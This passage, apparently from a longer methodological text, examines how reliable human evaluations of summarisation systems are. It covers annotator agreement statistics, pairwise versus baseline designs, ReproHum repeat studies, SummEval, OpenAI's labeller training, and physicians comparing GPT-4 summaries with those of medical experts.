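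Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement on these rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.703. However, for each article they kept only the highest of the three correlations between pairs of workers, so the average over all pairs must be lower. If three people ranked five summaries at random, the best-matching pair would still have an average correlation of about 0.35.

### Inconsistent workers and stable averages

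In the 2021 experiment, workers seldom all agreed on a summary in any format. On the 5-point scale, 88% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries received at least two different ratings. For best-worst scaling the figures were 75% and 70%, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign of better agreement. But best-worst scaling has only three labels (best, worst or neither), and three workers picking at random would disagree about 84% of the summaries, which is not much more than the actual workers did.

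Some of the disagreement came from individual workers' own inconsistency. A week after the first round, 43 workers repeated their blocks without advance notice, for a total of 860 annotations. On the Likert scale, a worker's second rating of a summary differed from the first by 0.92 points on average. If the second rating had been drawn at random from the distribution of all ratings, the average difference would have been roughly 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum. A single rating is therefore a weak predictor even of the same worker's rating a week later. The repeat gives no such figure for best-worst scaling, so it cannot show whether choices are steadier than ratings.

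Averaging removes much of this noise. On XSum, single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hides the 0.5 points by which BERTSUM trails the next system. But each half of the study contains 150 ratings per system. If these are independent, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.16, so BERTSUM should score clearly lower in both halves. On CNN/DailyMail, the standard error is about 0.12, but PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM differ by less than 0.03 points, so each half of that study would rank those three in an almost random order.

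The reliability of 0.46 is low partly because the workers judged three of the systems to be about equally good, and no format could rank equal systems reliably.

### How little four systems can prove

With only four systems, one outlier can determine nearly all of a split-half correlation. For example, if a second team gave BERTSUM the same last-place score as in the XSum ratings in the table of averages, but ranked the other three systems in exactly the opposite order, the correlation between the two teams would be 0.92, close to the published figure of 0.93.

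Best-worst scaling on CNN/DailyMail has the same problem, this time with the top-ranked system. If the two halves had agreed that BART was best but reversed the order of the other three systems, their correlation would still have been 0.88, the published figure. They may well have agreed on more than that, but the correlation cannot show it. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would agree on the best one by chance a quarter of the time.

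The comparison between formats is weak for the same reason. If we treat the four systems as a sample of all summarisers, the difference between 0.46 and 0.88 is smaller than its standard error on the transformed scale used to compare correlations. Best-worst scaling may be the better format for summaries of similar quality, but establishing that would require more systems.

By average score, BART came first on both datasets with the 5-point scale, the 10-point scale and best-worst scaling, and BERTSUM came last on XSum with all three. The rankings differed only among systems that were close together.

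### The cost of comparing every pair

Tang and colleagues left out pairwise comparison because, by their count, N items require N² judgments. However, annotators only need to compare summaries of the same article. Four systems form six pairs per article, so 100 articles need 600 comparisons from each set of annotators, rather than the 79,800 needed to compare all 400 summaries from one dataset with each other. That is one and a half times the 400 ratings that a Likert scale needs, and the articles take just as long to read.

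The number of comparisons becomes a problem when there are many systems. With 20 systems, each article needs 190 comparisons if annotators compare every pair, or 19 if they compare each system only with the baseline.

Comparing each new system only with a baseline loses information about how the new systems differ from one another. Suppose two of them summarise the Harlow Bridge story, and both correct the length of the repairs to eight weeks. One makes no mistakes, while the other gives the cost as £410,000 instead of £400,000. An annotator could fairly mark both as better than the baseline on faithfulness, and the labels would not show that the first is more faithful than the second. If the baseline is so weak that every new system beats it on nearly every article, their net win rates will all be close to 100, and researchers can't rank them.

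Researchers can also compare every pair of systems with the same total number of judgments by collecting fewer for each pair. Suppose a study collects 900 judgments on a baseline and three rivals. The baseline-only design gives each rival 300 judgments against the baseline, and the all-pairs design gives each pair 150. But the all-pairs design also provides indirect evidence. If Rival A does well against Rival B, and Rival B does well against the baseline, then Rival A is probably better than the baseline. The errors of the two steps add up, so an indirect route with 150 judgments at each step provides only as much evidence as 75 direct judgments. There are two such routes between any two of the four systems, so the all-pairs design provides the equivalent of 150 + 75 + 75 = 300 direct judgments for each pair.

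| Comparison | Baseline-only design | All-pairs design |
|---|---|---|
| A rival with the baseline | Worth 300 judgments | Worth 300 judgments |
| A rival with another rival | Worth 150 judgments | Worth 300 judgments |

For the same number of judgments, comparing every pair is just as precise about the baseline and twice as informative about how the rivals compare with each other. This assumes that the judgments are independent and that quality lies on a single scale, so that one margin can be added to another. The single-scale assumption may fail when systems make different kinds of errors. Comparing each system only with the baseline can show whether each change improved on the old system without that assumption, and annotators can keep one summary in mind while they judge the rest. That design suits a developer who only needs to know about improvement over the baseline, but one who has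 to choose between several changes should have annotators compare at least the leading candidates directly.

### When other laboratories repeat the evaluation

Split-half reliability only simulates repeating a study. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published human evaluations of natural language processing systems, and several of these repeat studies compare summaries.

Junker (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, repeated a comparison of MemSum and NeuSum, two systems that summarise medical papers by selecting seven sentences from each. Annotators chose the summary with the better overall quality, using a human-written abstract for reference. In the original study, MemSum won 36 of the 60 comparisons in which the summaries differed. In the repeat, four students judged the same pairs and MemSum won 116 of 240, which reversed the ranking of the two systems. Agreement between the students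 was very low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17).

The reversal could be due to chance, since the original lead was not significant (p = 0.12) and the gap between 60% and 48% is small. In more than half of the pairs, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The original annotators could reportedly skip a pair they found too close to call, but the published version of the form had no skip button, so the students had to choose every time. Junker suggests that this led to more arbitrary choices.

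Two other laboratories repeated Puduppully and Lapata's (2021) all-pairs evaluation and got opposite results. In the original study, crowd workers compared summaries of basketball games written by a human and by four programs that worked from tables of statistics. They compared every pair of these five sources and chose the better summary for grammar, coherence and lack of repetition, without a tie option. *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023) reports the repeat at Tilburg University, and *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Arvan and Parde, 2023) reports the one in Chicago. Each laboratory collected 1,800 choices on 20 games. The table shows the coherence scores, calculated as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

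| Source of the summary | Original | Tilburg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | +46.3 | −0.4 | +12.5 |
| Macro (the proposed system) | +10.4 | +0.4 | +5.8 |
| Hierarchical model | +4.6 | −10.4 | +9.2 |
| Older neural model | −8.3 | −15.0 | −7.5 |
| Templates | −52.9 | +25.4 | −20.0 |

The template system ranked worst of the five systems in the original study and in Chicago, but best in Tilburg. Over all three questions, the Chicago scores correlated with the original scores at 0.90. The Tilburg rank correlations with the original were slightly negative for every question. Alpha was 0.47 in the original study, between 0.04 and 0.20 in Tilburg and −0.01 in Chicago.

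van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that their study and the original were both too small. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each coherence score rests on 240 choices. If those were independent, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, and the two laboratories' scores for the template system would be five standard errors apart. But the choices were not independent, because workers could do as many tasks as they liked. One Tilburg worker made 36 choices on a single question. Which workers happened to take part may have mattered more than the number of choices.

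The quality checks also make the Chicago result less independent than it looks. Any worker who judged a template summary more coherent than the human-written one could not take part in later batches. Arvan and Parde ran their study second and also excluded everyone the Tilburg team had excluded. The check therefore removed people who disagreed with the original result, which would have pushed the Chicago scores towards it. A safer check would plant an error that makes one summary indisputably worse.

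Repeat studies sometimes reproduce the original results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) collected new rankings of three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks, judged on how well they covered the important points, and found much the same pattern as the original study. But the tie rate can change from one group of annotators to another. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a comparison of the fluency of generated text, and its participants chose "equal fluency" less often than the original ones. A developer who plans a study around a published tie rate may therefore get more or fewer decisive judgments than expected.

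Average ratings are also hard to compare across studies. When Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of fluency ratings in *ReproHum #0033-3*, the differences between systems were similar, but all the systems scored lower. BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 4.02 for factual consistency in the 2021 experiment and 4.79 in the 2026 one, which used different articles, workers, instructions and BART settings. That difference of 0.77 points is almost five times the gap between the best and worst systems in the 2021 ratings. A developer therefore cannot judge a new system by comparing its average rating with a published one, and needs the same annotators to rate the baseline too.

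## Training annotators: SummEval's experts and OpenAI's contract labellers

Most of the crowd workers in the experiments so far qualified through their approval records, which show that earlier employers accepted their work but not that they would spot a wrong date in a summary. Researchers who want better judgments can recruit people who know the subject, train people for the task, or test many candidates and keep the few who pass. All three methods tend to raise agreement between annotators, but it is harder to establish whether they also make the judgments more accurate.

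### Five crowd workers and three experts

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 systems. Five crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, which makes 12,800 sets of scores. Two of the dimensions were consistency, which corresponds to faithfulness, and relevance, which corresponds to informativeness, except that annotators also lowered the relevance score for redundant content. The other two were coherence (whether the sentences fit together) and fluency (whether each sentence reads well).

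The workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a student thesis on it. Both groups followed the same instructions.

Only the experts had a second round. If one expert's score differed from another's by more than two points, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the first expert reviewed their score. If scores differed by more than two points without this pattern, all three experts reviewed them. They could see one another's scores and discuss the case.

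Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers. For the experts, it was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second. Before the second round, the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did. Yet the two groups' average scores had a correlation close to 0. Random noise is an unlikely explanation. With alphas of 0.49 and 0.41, the averages of five workers and three experts should correlate at about 0.75 if both groups are judging the same thing. That figure is approximate, because the paper gives one alpha per group for all four dimensions together, but it is far above 0.

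The workers seem to have agreed on a general impression. Fabbri and colleagues found that a worker's scores for a summary tended to be similar on all four dimensions. Their examples include three summaries of a news story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist was filming:

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
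| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive ("camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The guard slipped on the manhole cover, and the camera caught the incident. The experts noticed that one summary mixed this up, but the crowd largely missed the error. The crowd also gave the repetitive summary a low score for consistency, although its facts were right. If the repetitive summary had been the baseline, the crowd's scores would have put the summary with the manhole error marginally ahead of the accurate one on faithfulness.

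### Better judgment or convergence

These examples suggest that the experts judged faithfulness better than the crowd did, but they do not show that the second round improved the experts' judgments.

Suppose a summary of the Harlow Bridge story is correct except for the invented lorry. Two experts overlook the lorry and give the summary 5 for consistency. The third notices it and gives 2. Under the second-round rule, only the third expert has to look again. A confident expert would point out the lorry, and alpha would rise because the others would lower their scores. A less confident one might decide that 2 was harsh and raise it to 4, which would also increase alpha.

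Changing very few scores can also raise alpha this much. Fabbri and colleagues used the version of alpha that squares the differences between scores, so large gaps count heavily. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 differ by 0, 3 and 3 points, which gives an average squared difference of 6. For scores of 5, 4 and 4, the average is only 0.67. If a tenth of the summaries get 5, 5 and 2 and the rest get 5, 4 and 4, that tenth accounts for half of all the disagreement. Changing every 2 to a 5 would then halve the disagreement, although only one score in thirty would change. The published rise in alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 implies a fall of about this size, since 1 − 0.71 is about half of 1 − 0.41 (assuming that the disagreement expected by chance stays the same).

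Fabbri and colleagues saw the risk that scores would drift towards the first-round average and encouraged the experts to remain critical. Some of the rise in agreement is probably genuine. When two experts differ by three points on consistency, one of them has usually missed or misread something, and rereading the article can settle the matter. A three-point gap on relevance is harder to interpret, because both experts may have read the article carefully and valued different parts of it. After the second round, the experts still disagreed most on relevance and coherence.

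Annotators can review their disagreements with less pressure to conform. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had two annotators independently label each of 1,600 summaries made of sentences or fragments copied from news articles. The annotators then settled their differences together on questions that leave little room for opinion, such as whether a "he" now refers to the wrong person. Whether a summary was otherwise misleading was more subjective, so only the annotator who had answered no looked again. That annotator could see the other's answer but was free to keep the no. Even after this step, at least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79. Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted only the 79 as misleading and reported both numbers, so readers can see how much disagreement remained.

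Their results also show that experts can agree closely and still pass over problems that their instructions do not cover. In *SummEval*, the experts gave nearly perfect consistency scores to three systems that copy whole sentences. Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, scored 4.98, NeuSum 4.98 and BanditSum 4.99. When Zhang, Wan and Bansal examined the same systems, they found an average of 0.05 types of problem per summary for Lead-3, 0.26 for NeuSum and 0.28 for BanditSum. They used a broader definition, which includes sentences that become ambiguous or misleading out of context. In one summary by another system, a fragment about 200 dead climbers runs into a fragment about clearing rubbish from Mount Everest, so the climbers seem to have died while cleaning the mountain, when they actually died trying to climb it.

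### How OpenAI trained its labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human judgments on a much larger scale, with almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries. They used these to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two summaries a person will prefer, and then used the reward model to train a summariser. The source texts were Reddit posts, mostly about relationships. In an earlier project by several of the same researchers, the labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time, the researchers set out to teach the labellers their own idea of a good summary.

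OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

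Before seeing the post, a labeller read the two summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeller then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement without paying for every judgment several times. They showed labellers cases of disagreement, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether the labellers' standards were shifting over the months, they included comparisons between the same baseline system's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

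### Agreement with the researchers

The percentages below exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference, so they do not measure agreement about ties. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The last column corrects for this chance agreement in the same way as alpha, assuming both answers were equally common.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
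|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers | 77% (± 2) | 0.54 |
| Researchers with one another | 73% (± 4) | 0.46 |
| Labellers with one another, in the training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| Researchers with one another, after discussing the cases | About 95% | 0.90 |

The labellers agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The four-point difference is within the margin of error, and it would not show that the labellers were better judges anyway, since they had kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers. With the 95% figure, as with the second round in *SummEval*, it is unclear whether discussion brought overlooked details to light or the more persuasive colleague won.

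Stiennon and colleagues also report two results that are more informative about accuracy. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group then compared the versions. This group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, or 76.4% when the edit had made the summary shorter. This is close to a test with known answers, because the intended answer came from one person's edit rather than a vote among the judges.

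The other check followed a surprising result on CNN/DailyMail, where the labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written reference summary. The researchers re-examined a sample of 143 comparisons and found 20 in which this preference was especially strong. In 13 of these the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The labellers therefore had good reasons for a preference that looked like a mistake. Training them to prefer the reference would have raised agreement but made their judgments less accurate.

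Leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. If those labellers had mostly been making random errors, removing them should have helped, although the smaller amount of training data may have cancelled out the benefit. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, from 72% for a single labeller.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes later work on a different task, in which labellers chose between answers to users' instructions. Selection again favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Even so, the trained labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers often had a second labeller comment in detail on the first one's work. The first labeller could respond, and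 so could defend an unusual judgment if there was a good reason for it.

### Accuracy and coverage as separate scores

Labellers gave one overall verdict on each of the 65,000 comparisons. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with the essence of the post first and accuracy third, and said that labellers would learn to balance them through practice and feedback. Labellers therefore learned how to trade off informativeness against faithfulness from the researchers' choices rather than from a written rule.

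In a smaller evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score accuracy and coverage separately from 1 to 7, along with coherence and overall quality. The instructions defined only some of the points on each scale:

| Score | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong or invented | Nothing relevant to the post |
| 4 | At least one substantial statement that the post contradicts or does not contain | At least one important piece of information missing |
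| 5 | The most a summary can get if it has any such statement, however small | (not defined) |
| 7 | Nothing incorrect or misleading | All the important information |

On the bridge story, the baseline's "six weeks" would probably count as a substantial error and limit its accuracy score to about 4. Rival A makes the same error and also gets the lorry wrong, but the rubric has no rule for how much a second error should lower the score. Labellers would have to work that out from feedback.

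One of the paper's examples shows why the separate questions matter. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She is also having trouble organising her bridal party. One summary covers both the dress and the bridal party, but includes a doubt she never expresses about whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers preferred the broader summary and three preferred the accurate one.

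The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so it does not show how common such splits are. But the seven labellers may not have disagreed about the facts. If asked about informativeness and faithfulness separately, they could all have said that the broader summary was more informative but less faithful. More training could also have produced a unanimous overall verdict, but only by teaching all seven to weigh an error against an omission in the same way.

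### Screening instead of training

OpenAI's procedure took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Most research groups lack the resources for that, and many instead test prospective annotators.

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* screened Mechanical Turk workers with three summaries that contained factual errors. To pass, workers had to describe the errors correctly. Workers could guess a rating, but they were unlikely to guess a specific error, such as a wrong city. The selected workers then rated faithfulness from one to three stars, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.57 on XSum.

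The figure for CNN/DailyMail is better than it looks, because about 94% of the summaries had no factual error according to the majority verdicts. As the CLIFF results showed, alpha is low when most summaries get the same verdict unless annotators agree on which few are different, so these workers must often have found the same errors. The test may not be the only reason they agreed, since it is easier to agree about a sentence when the relevant passage stands out. The workers judged one sentence at a time, on a form that shaded the passages of the article most related to it and removed the least related ones.

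For informativeness, workers who had passed the faithfulness test took a second test on three more documents. Those who passed then chose the most and least informative of five summaries. Alpha was only 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.32 on XSum. The researchers had mixed the three test documents into the real task as a check, and the workers answered all of them correctly. Since the workers had already seen these documents, this shows that they were paying attention, but not that they could identify the best summary of a new article.

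The gap between the two questions is hard to interpret because their formats differed. All five summaries came from the same model, using different methods of choosing words, so some must have been about equally informative. Workers were instructed to pick at random if several summaries tied for best or worst, so some of the recorded disagreement comes from those random picks. A better, tie or worse question might have given a higher alpha.

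Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, needed medical knowledge. Their systems wrote conclusions for reviews of clinical trials, and annotators judged factuality by comparing each one with the conclusion that the reviewers had published, not with the trials themselves. One of the authors, a doctor, scored 50 summaries of ten reviews. Three candidates with medical training then scored the same 50. Two of them gave every summary high scores, even when it plainly contradicted the published conclusion, and the researchers rejected both. The third reached a weighted kappa of 0.535 with the doctor on factuality. (The weighting makes large differences count more than small ones.)

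The rejected candidates show that professional knowledge does not guarantee careful reading. But the accepted candidate later agreed much less with the doctor. On ten further reviews, kappa for factuality was 0.04, and the doctor's scores were on average 1.62 points higher on a five-point scale. The agreement measured during selection was probably too high, because it came from a small sample and was also the basis for choosing the annotator. The doctor reviewed the large differences and considered most of them reasonable, but this was not an independent check. In a typical case, the published conclusion found no reliable evidence but hinted at a possible benefit, and the instructions did not make clear how many points a summary should lose for reporting only the lack of evidence. The researchers needed to ask a more exact question, because more careful reading would not have resolved this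 ambiguity.

Comparing summaries with a baseline would have avoided part of the problem, because annotators who differ in strictness may still prefer the same summary. Here, both the hired annotator and the doctor gave the main new method a higher average score than the version it built on (3.46 against 2.92 for the annotator, 3.70 against 3.35 for the doctor), although the difference in the doctor's scores was not significant on its own.

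### Agreement without a link to the experts

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested screening most thoroughly. They started with 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. The workers read explanations of six qualities, including faithfulness and saliency (how well a summary captures the important information), with good and bad examples, and had to restate the instructions in their own words. Each worker then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. One document contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers failed to follow. 26 workers passed with at most one mistake, and 12 of those finished about an hour of saliency ratings. The procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who qualified.

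On a new task, eight of these workers rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. Filtering the unscreened workers afterwards with a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability raised their alpha to 0.38.

The researchers then compared the screened workers' scores with those of experts on 50 of the questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The true correlation could therefore be fairly high or strongly negative, and Zhang, Mille and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. They warn that their procedure does not guarantee correct judgments. Scores from workers at CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted annotators, correlated with the screened workers' scores, but their correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.08, with an equally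 wide interval. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same questions, so the experts' scores were not simply noise.

The crowd workers in *SummEval* had also agreed with one another but not with the experts. Here, two separately recruited groups agreed with each other, but even that did not establish that they agreed with the experts. The screened workers had at least matched the researchers' answers on three summaries, but the final hour of ratings mainly selected for persistence. One worker who completed that hour had submitted most of the ratings in less time than it takes to read the articles.

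### Missed errors and real differences

Annotators can often settle a disagreement about faithfulness by pointing to the article. If one has missed the eight weeks in the Harlow Bridge story, the others can show them the sentence. Training can teach people to look for such errors, and a test that requires them to describe errors can exclude those who find none. Practice with feedback can also correct misreadings of the instructions, such as treating repetition as a factual error. The CLIFF judges' practice on 600 summaries helped in this way. Researchers can measure the improvement by planting errors in new summaries and counting how many the annotators find before and after training. That count does not depend on agreement between annotators.

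When people disagree about informativeness, there is often no such sentence to point to. Suppose two accurate summaries of the bridge story have the same length, but one gives the closing date and the detour, and the other gives the cost and the cracks. Five of ten readers drive across the bridge every day and prefer the summary with the date. The other five pay for the repairs through their taxes and prefer the one with the cost. The net win rate is zero, and the readers agree no more than they would by chance. A researcher who thinks the date matters most could train all ten to choose that summary. Agreement would be perfect and the net win rate would be 100, but the other summary would still serve half of the readers better.

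Such training is legitimate if the summaries are for drivers and the instructions make this clear. The labellers are then answering a narrower question, so they are right to give the summary with the cost a low score. OpenAI went some way towards this by instructing labellers, in its coverage rubric, that a good summary should match the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice. Training becomes a problem when it only passes on the researchers' preferences and the paper presents the result as what readers want. Stiennon and colleagues describe deciding what makes a good summary as "fairly straightforward", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers agreeing only 73% of the time before discussion. They do advise against treating researchers' labels as the standard for tasks with more complex objectives.

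One result from Zhang, Mille and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement about informativeness is over which information is important, rather than what a summary contains. Their screened workers had an alpha of 0.40 when they judged for themselves how well a summary captured the important information, and 0.53 when they compared its content with that of a reference summary. The two tasks used different scales and only eight of the twelve workers completed the second, so this is weak evidence. But it makes sense that people agree more when somebody else has already chosen the important points. The second alpha does not measure how much people would disagree about the reference writer's choice of those points.

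Researchers can also rank systems without removing this disagreement. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* reports an alpha of only 0.22 for informativeness on CNN/DailyMail, yet one system had a best-worst score of 31.0 and the next had 8.5. Over 200 articles with three workers each, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. For informativeness, it therefore seems better to collect independent judgments from more people than to train a few until they agree. If annotators discuss their judgments, researchers should keep the original labels and publish both sets, so that readers can see which judgments changed and how.

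## Physicians comparing model summaries with those of medical experts

Checking a summary of a hospital note takes medical knowledge as well as the careful reading needed to check a news summary. Doctors already write such summaries at work, so researchers can use them as a baseline. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues had ten physicians compare summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts.

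Van Veen and colleagues stopped adding models to their study in July 2023, and GPT-4, one of the models they tested, is now several generations behind. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models summarise medical text, but the study's method of comparing models with experts still matters because later studies adopt it or respond to it.

The physicians judged three kinds of summary:

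| Task | Source | Summary | Who wrote the expert version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | The detailed findings from a scan | A short "impression" | Doctors, during routine care |
| Patient questions | A message to the US National Library of Medicine | One question of 15 words or fewer | Three medical experts, for a research dataset |
| Progress notes | A doctor's notes on an intensive-care patient | A list of the patient's main problems | Intensive-care doctors |

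Van Veen and colleagues first compared eight models using automatic metrics, and GPT-4 did best. For each new text, they found the most similar texts in a training set and added them, with the experts' summaries of them, to GPT-4's prompt so the model could imitate the experts' style. Physicians did not rate summaries for a fourth task, summarising doctor-patient conversations, because the transcripts were too long.

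Five radiologists judged the summaries of radiology reports, and five hospitalists (doctors who look after patients in hospital) judged those for the other two tasks. For each task, every physician saw the same 100 texts, each with two summaries in random order, and was not told where each summary came from. Van Veen and colleagues also standardised capital letters and punctuation, which could have revealed which summary was the model's. The physicians answered which summary captured more of the important information (completeness), which contained less false information (correctness), and which contained less unimportant information (conciseness). Completeness corresponds to informativeness, and correctness to faithfulness. Each answer was on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one summary through a tie to a strong preference for the other.

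The physicians were not told who or what had written each summary, but they still guessed. One found a urinary tract infection in a problem list that the notes did not support, and wrongly assumed that the model, rather than the medical expert, had invented it. All ten physicians were also co-authors of the paper, and one had advised on the study's design, so they knew the purpose of the study when they judged the summaries.

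### How 45% equivalent and 36% superior came about

For each of three tasks, five physicians compared summaries of 100 texts on three questions, giving 4,500 judgments. They rated GPT-4's summary better in 36%, tied in 45% and worse in 19%, a net win rate of 17 percentage points. Van Veen and colleagues emphasise that the model was equivalent or superior in a majority of cases, 81% by these figures, but the experts were equivalent or superior in 64%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries*, a news item from the university behind the study, physicians preferred the AI summaries "more often than not". That is correct only if ties are excluded, in which case the model won 65% of the remaining judgments.

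Pooling verdicts from the three questions could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model wins 70% of the verdicts on completeness and loses 10%, wins 10% on correctness and loses 35%, and wins 28% on conciseness and loses 12%. Its pooled result is also 36% won, 45% tied and 19% lost, although its summaries are clearly less faithful than the experts'.

The average scores show that this did not happen here. The scale runs from −10 to 10, where positive scores favour GPT-4 and a slight preference counts as 5 points. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.001.

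| | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8* | 1.7* | 0.0 |
| Patient questions | 1.6* | 0.6* | 0.6* |
| Progress notes | 2.6* | 0.4 | 0.6* |
| All tasks | 2.3* | 0.8* | 0.4* |

Completeness accounts for about two-thirds of the model's combined lead. On every task, all five physicians gave GPT-4 a positive average for completeness. The model's summaries were only slightly longer than the experts' (for radiology, for example, 47 tokens against 44, where a token is a word or part of one), so extra length does not explain the result. The lead on correctness is much smaller and comes mostly from radiology.

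On progress notes, correctness averaged 0.4 because the model's wins and losses nearly cancelled out, not because the summaries were equally accurate. The hospitalists agreed fairly well about which summaries were better. One of GPT-4's worst summaries, which averaged −7 for correctness, listed eosinophilia, an excess of a type of white blood cell, for a patient whose notes recorded those cells at 0.0%.

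Some of the pooled ties also provide little information about the summaries. For patient questions, one hospitalist's scores for correctness and conciseness both averaged 0.0 with no variation, which means that physician rated all 100 pairs equal on both criteria. These 200 verdicts make up about a tenth of all ties in the study. The other four hospitalists saw some differences in the same pairs.

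Van Veen and colleagues measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances. They report 0.63 for completeness, 0.56 for correctness and 0.38 for conciseness. These figures describe the reliability of five physicians' average, which is always higher than that of one physician. For a single physician, the standard conversion is

r₁ = r₅ / (5 − 4r₅)

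which gives about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.11. By this measure, specialists judging medical text agreed no better than the judges in Cao and Wang's studies did on the informativeness of news summaries. For conciseness in radiology, the average of 0.0 conceals a real difference of opinion: two radiologists gave the model an average of 1.2 and another gave it −1.7.

*Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), the preprint of the paper by Van Veen and colleagues, made the stronger claim that the radiologists never preferred the expert's summary for correctness in any of the 500 radiology comparisons. The final version omits this claim, and its scores rule it out. One radiologist's correctness scores averaged 0.6, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Scores between 0 and 10 with that average could not vary so much, so some must have been negative, which means this radiologist sometimes preferred the expert's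 summary.

### Experts who knew more than the text

The radiologists and GPT-4 did not work from the same source, as two programs being compared would. A radiologist who writes an impression has seen the scan and often earlier ones, while GPT-4 had only the written findings. Some expert impressions therefore compared the scan with a previous one, which the findings could not support. Van Veen and colleagues told the physicians to disregard references to earlier scans.

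Other outside knowledge is harder to recognise. If an intensive-care doctor lists a condition that they know the patient has but that the notes omit, the list is right about the patient and unfaithful to the notes. This could affect the paper's count of fabricated information, given here as a percentage of samples:

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
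| Changing a fact | 2% | 4% |
| Adding something that the source does not support | 5% | 12% |

The gap is widest in the last row, where an expert's outside knowledge would count against them. Some of these additions were probably mistakes, but the count doesn't distinguish mistakes from outside knowledge. The first row includes cases where a patient wrote "diabetes and neuropathy" and the expert shortened it to "diabetic neuropathy", which means nerve damage caused by diabetes. GPT-4 kept the patient's words, which the physicians liked in some cases but not in others.

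In radiology, the experts sometimes confused left and right. An impression that puts a problem on the left when the findings put it on the right is unfaithful. But the error could be in the findings, in which case the impression would be safer to act on, and annotators could not discover this by judging faithfulness.

Having experts write new summaries from the same material as the model avoids most of these problems. Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) did this in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, using two documents on rehabilitation after knee injuries. Three senior physiotherapists together wrote a 300-word summary of each document, following the same instructions as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. Three others rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. These models are newer than GPT-4,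 but newer ones have already replaced them too.

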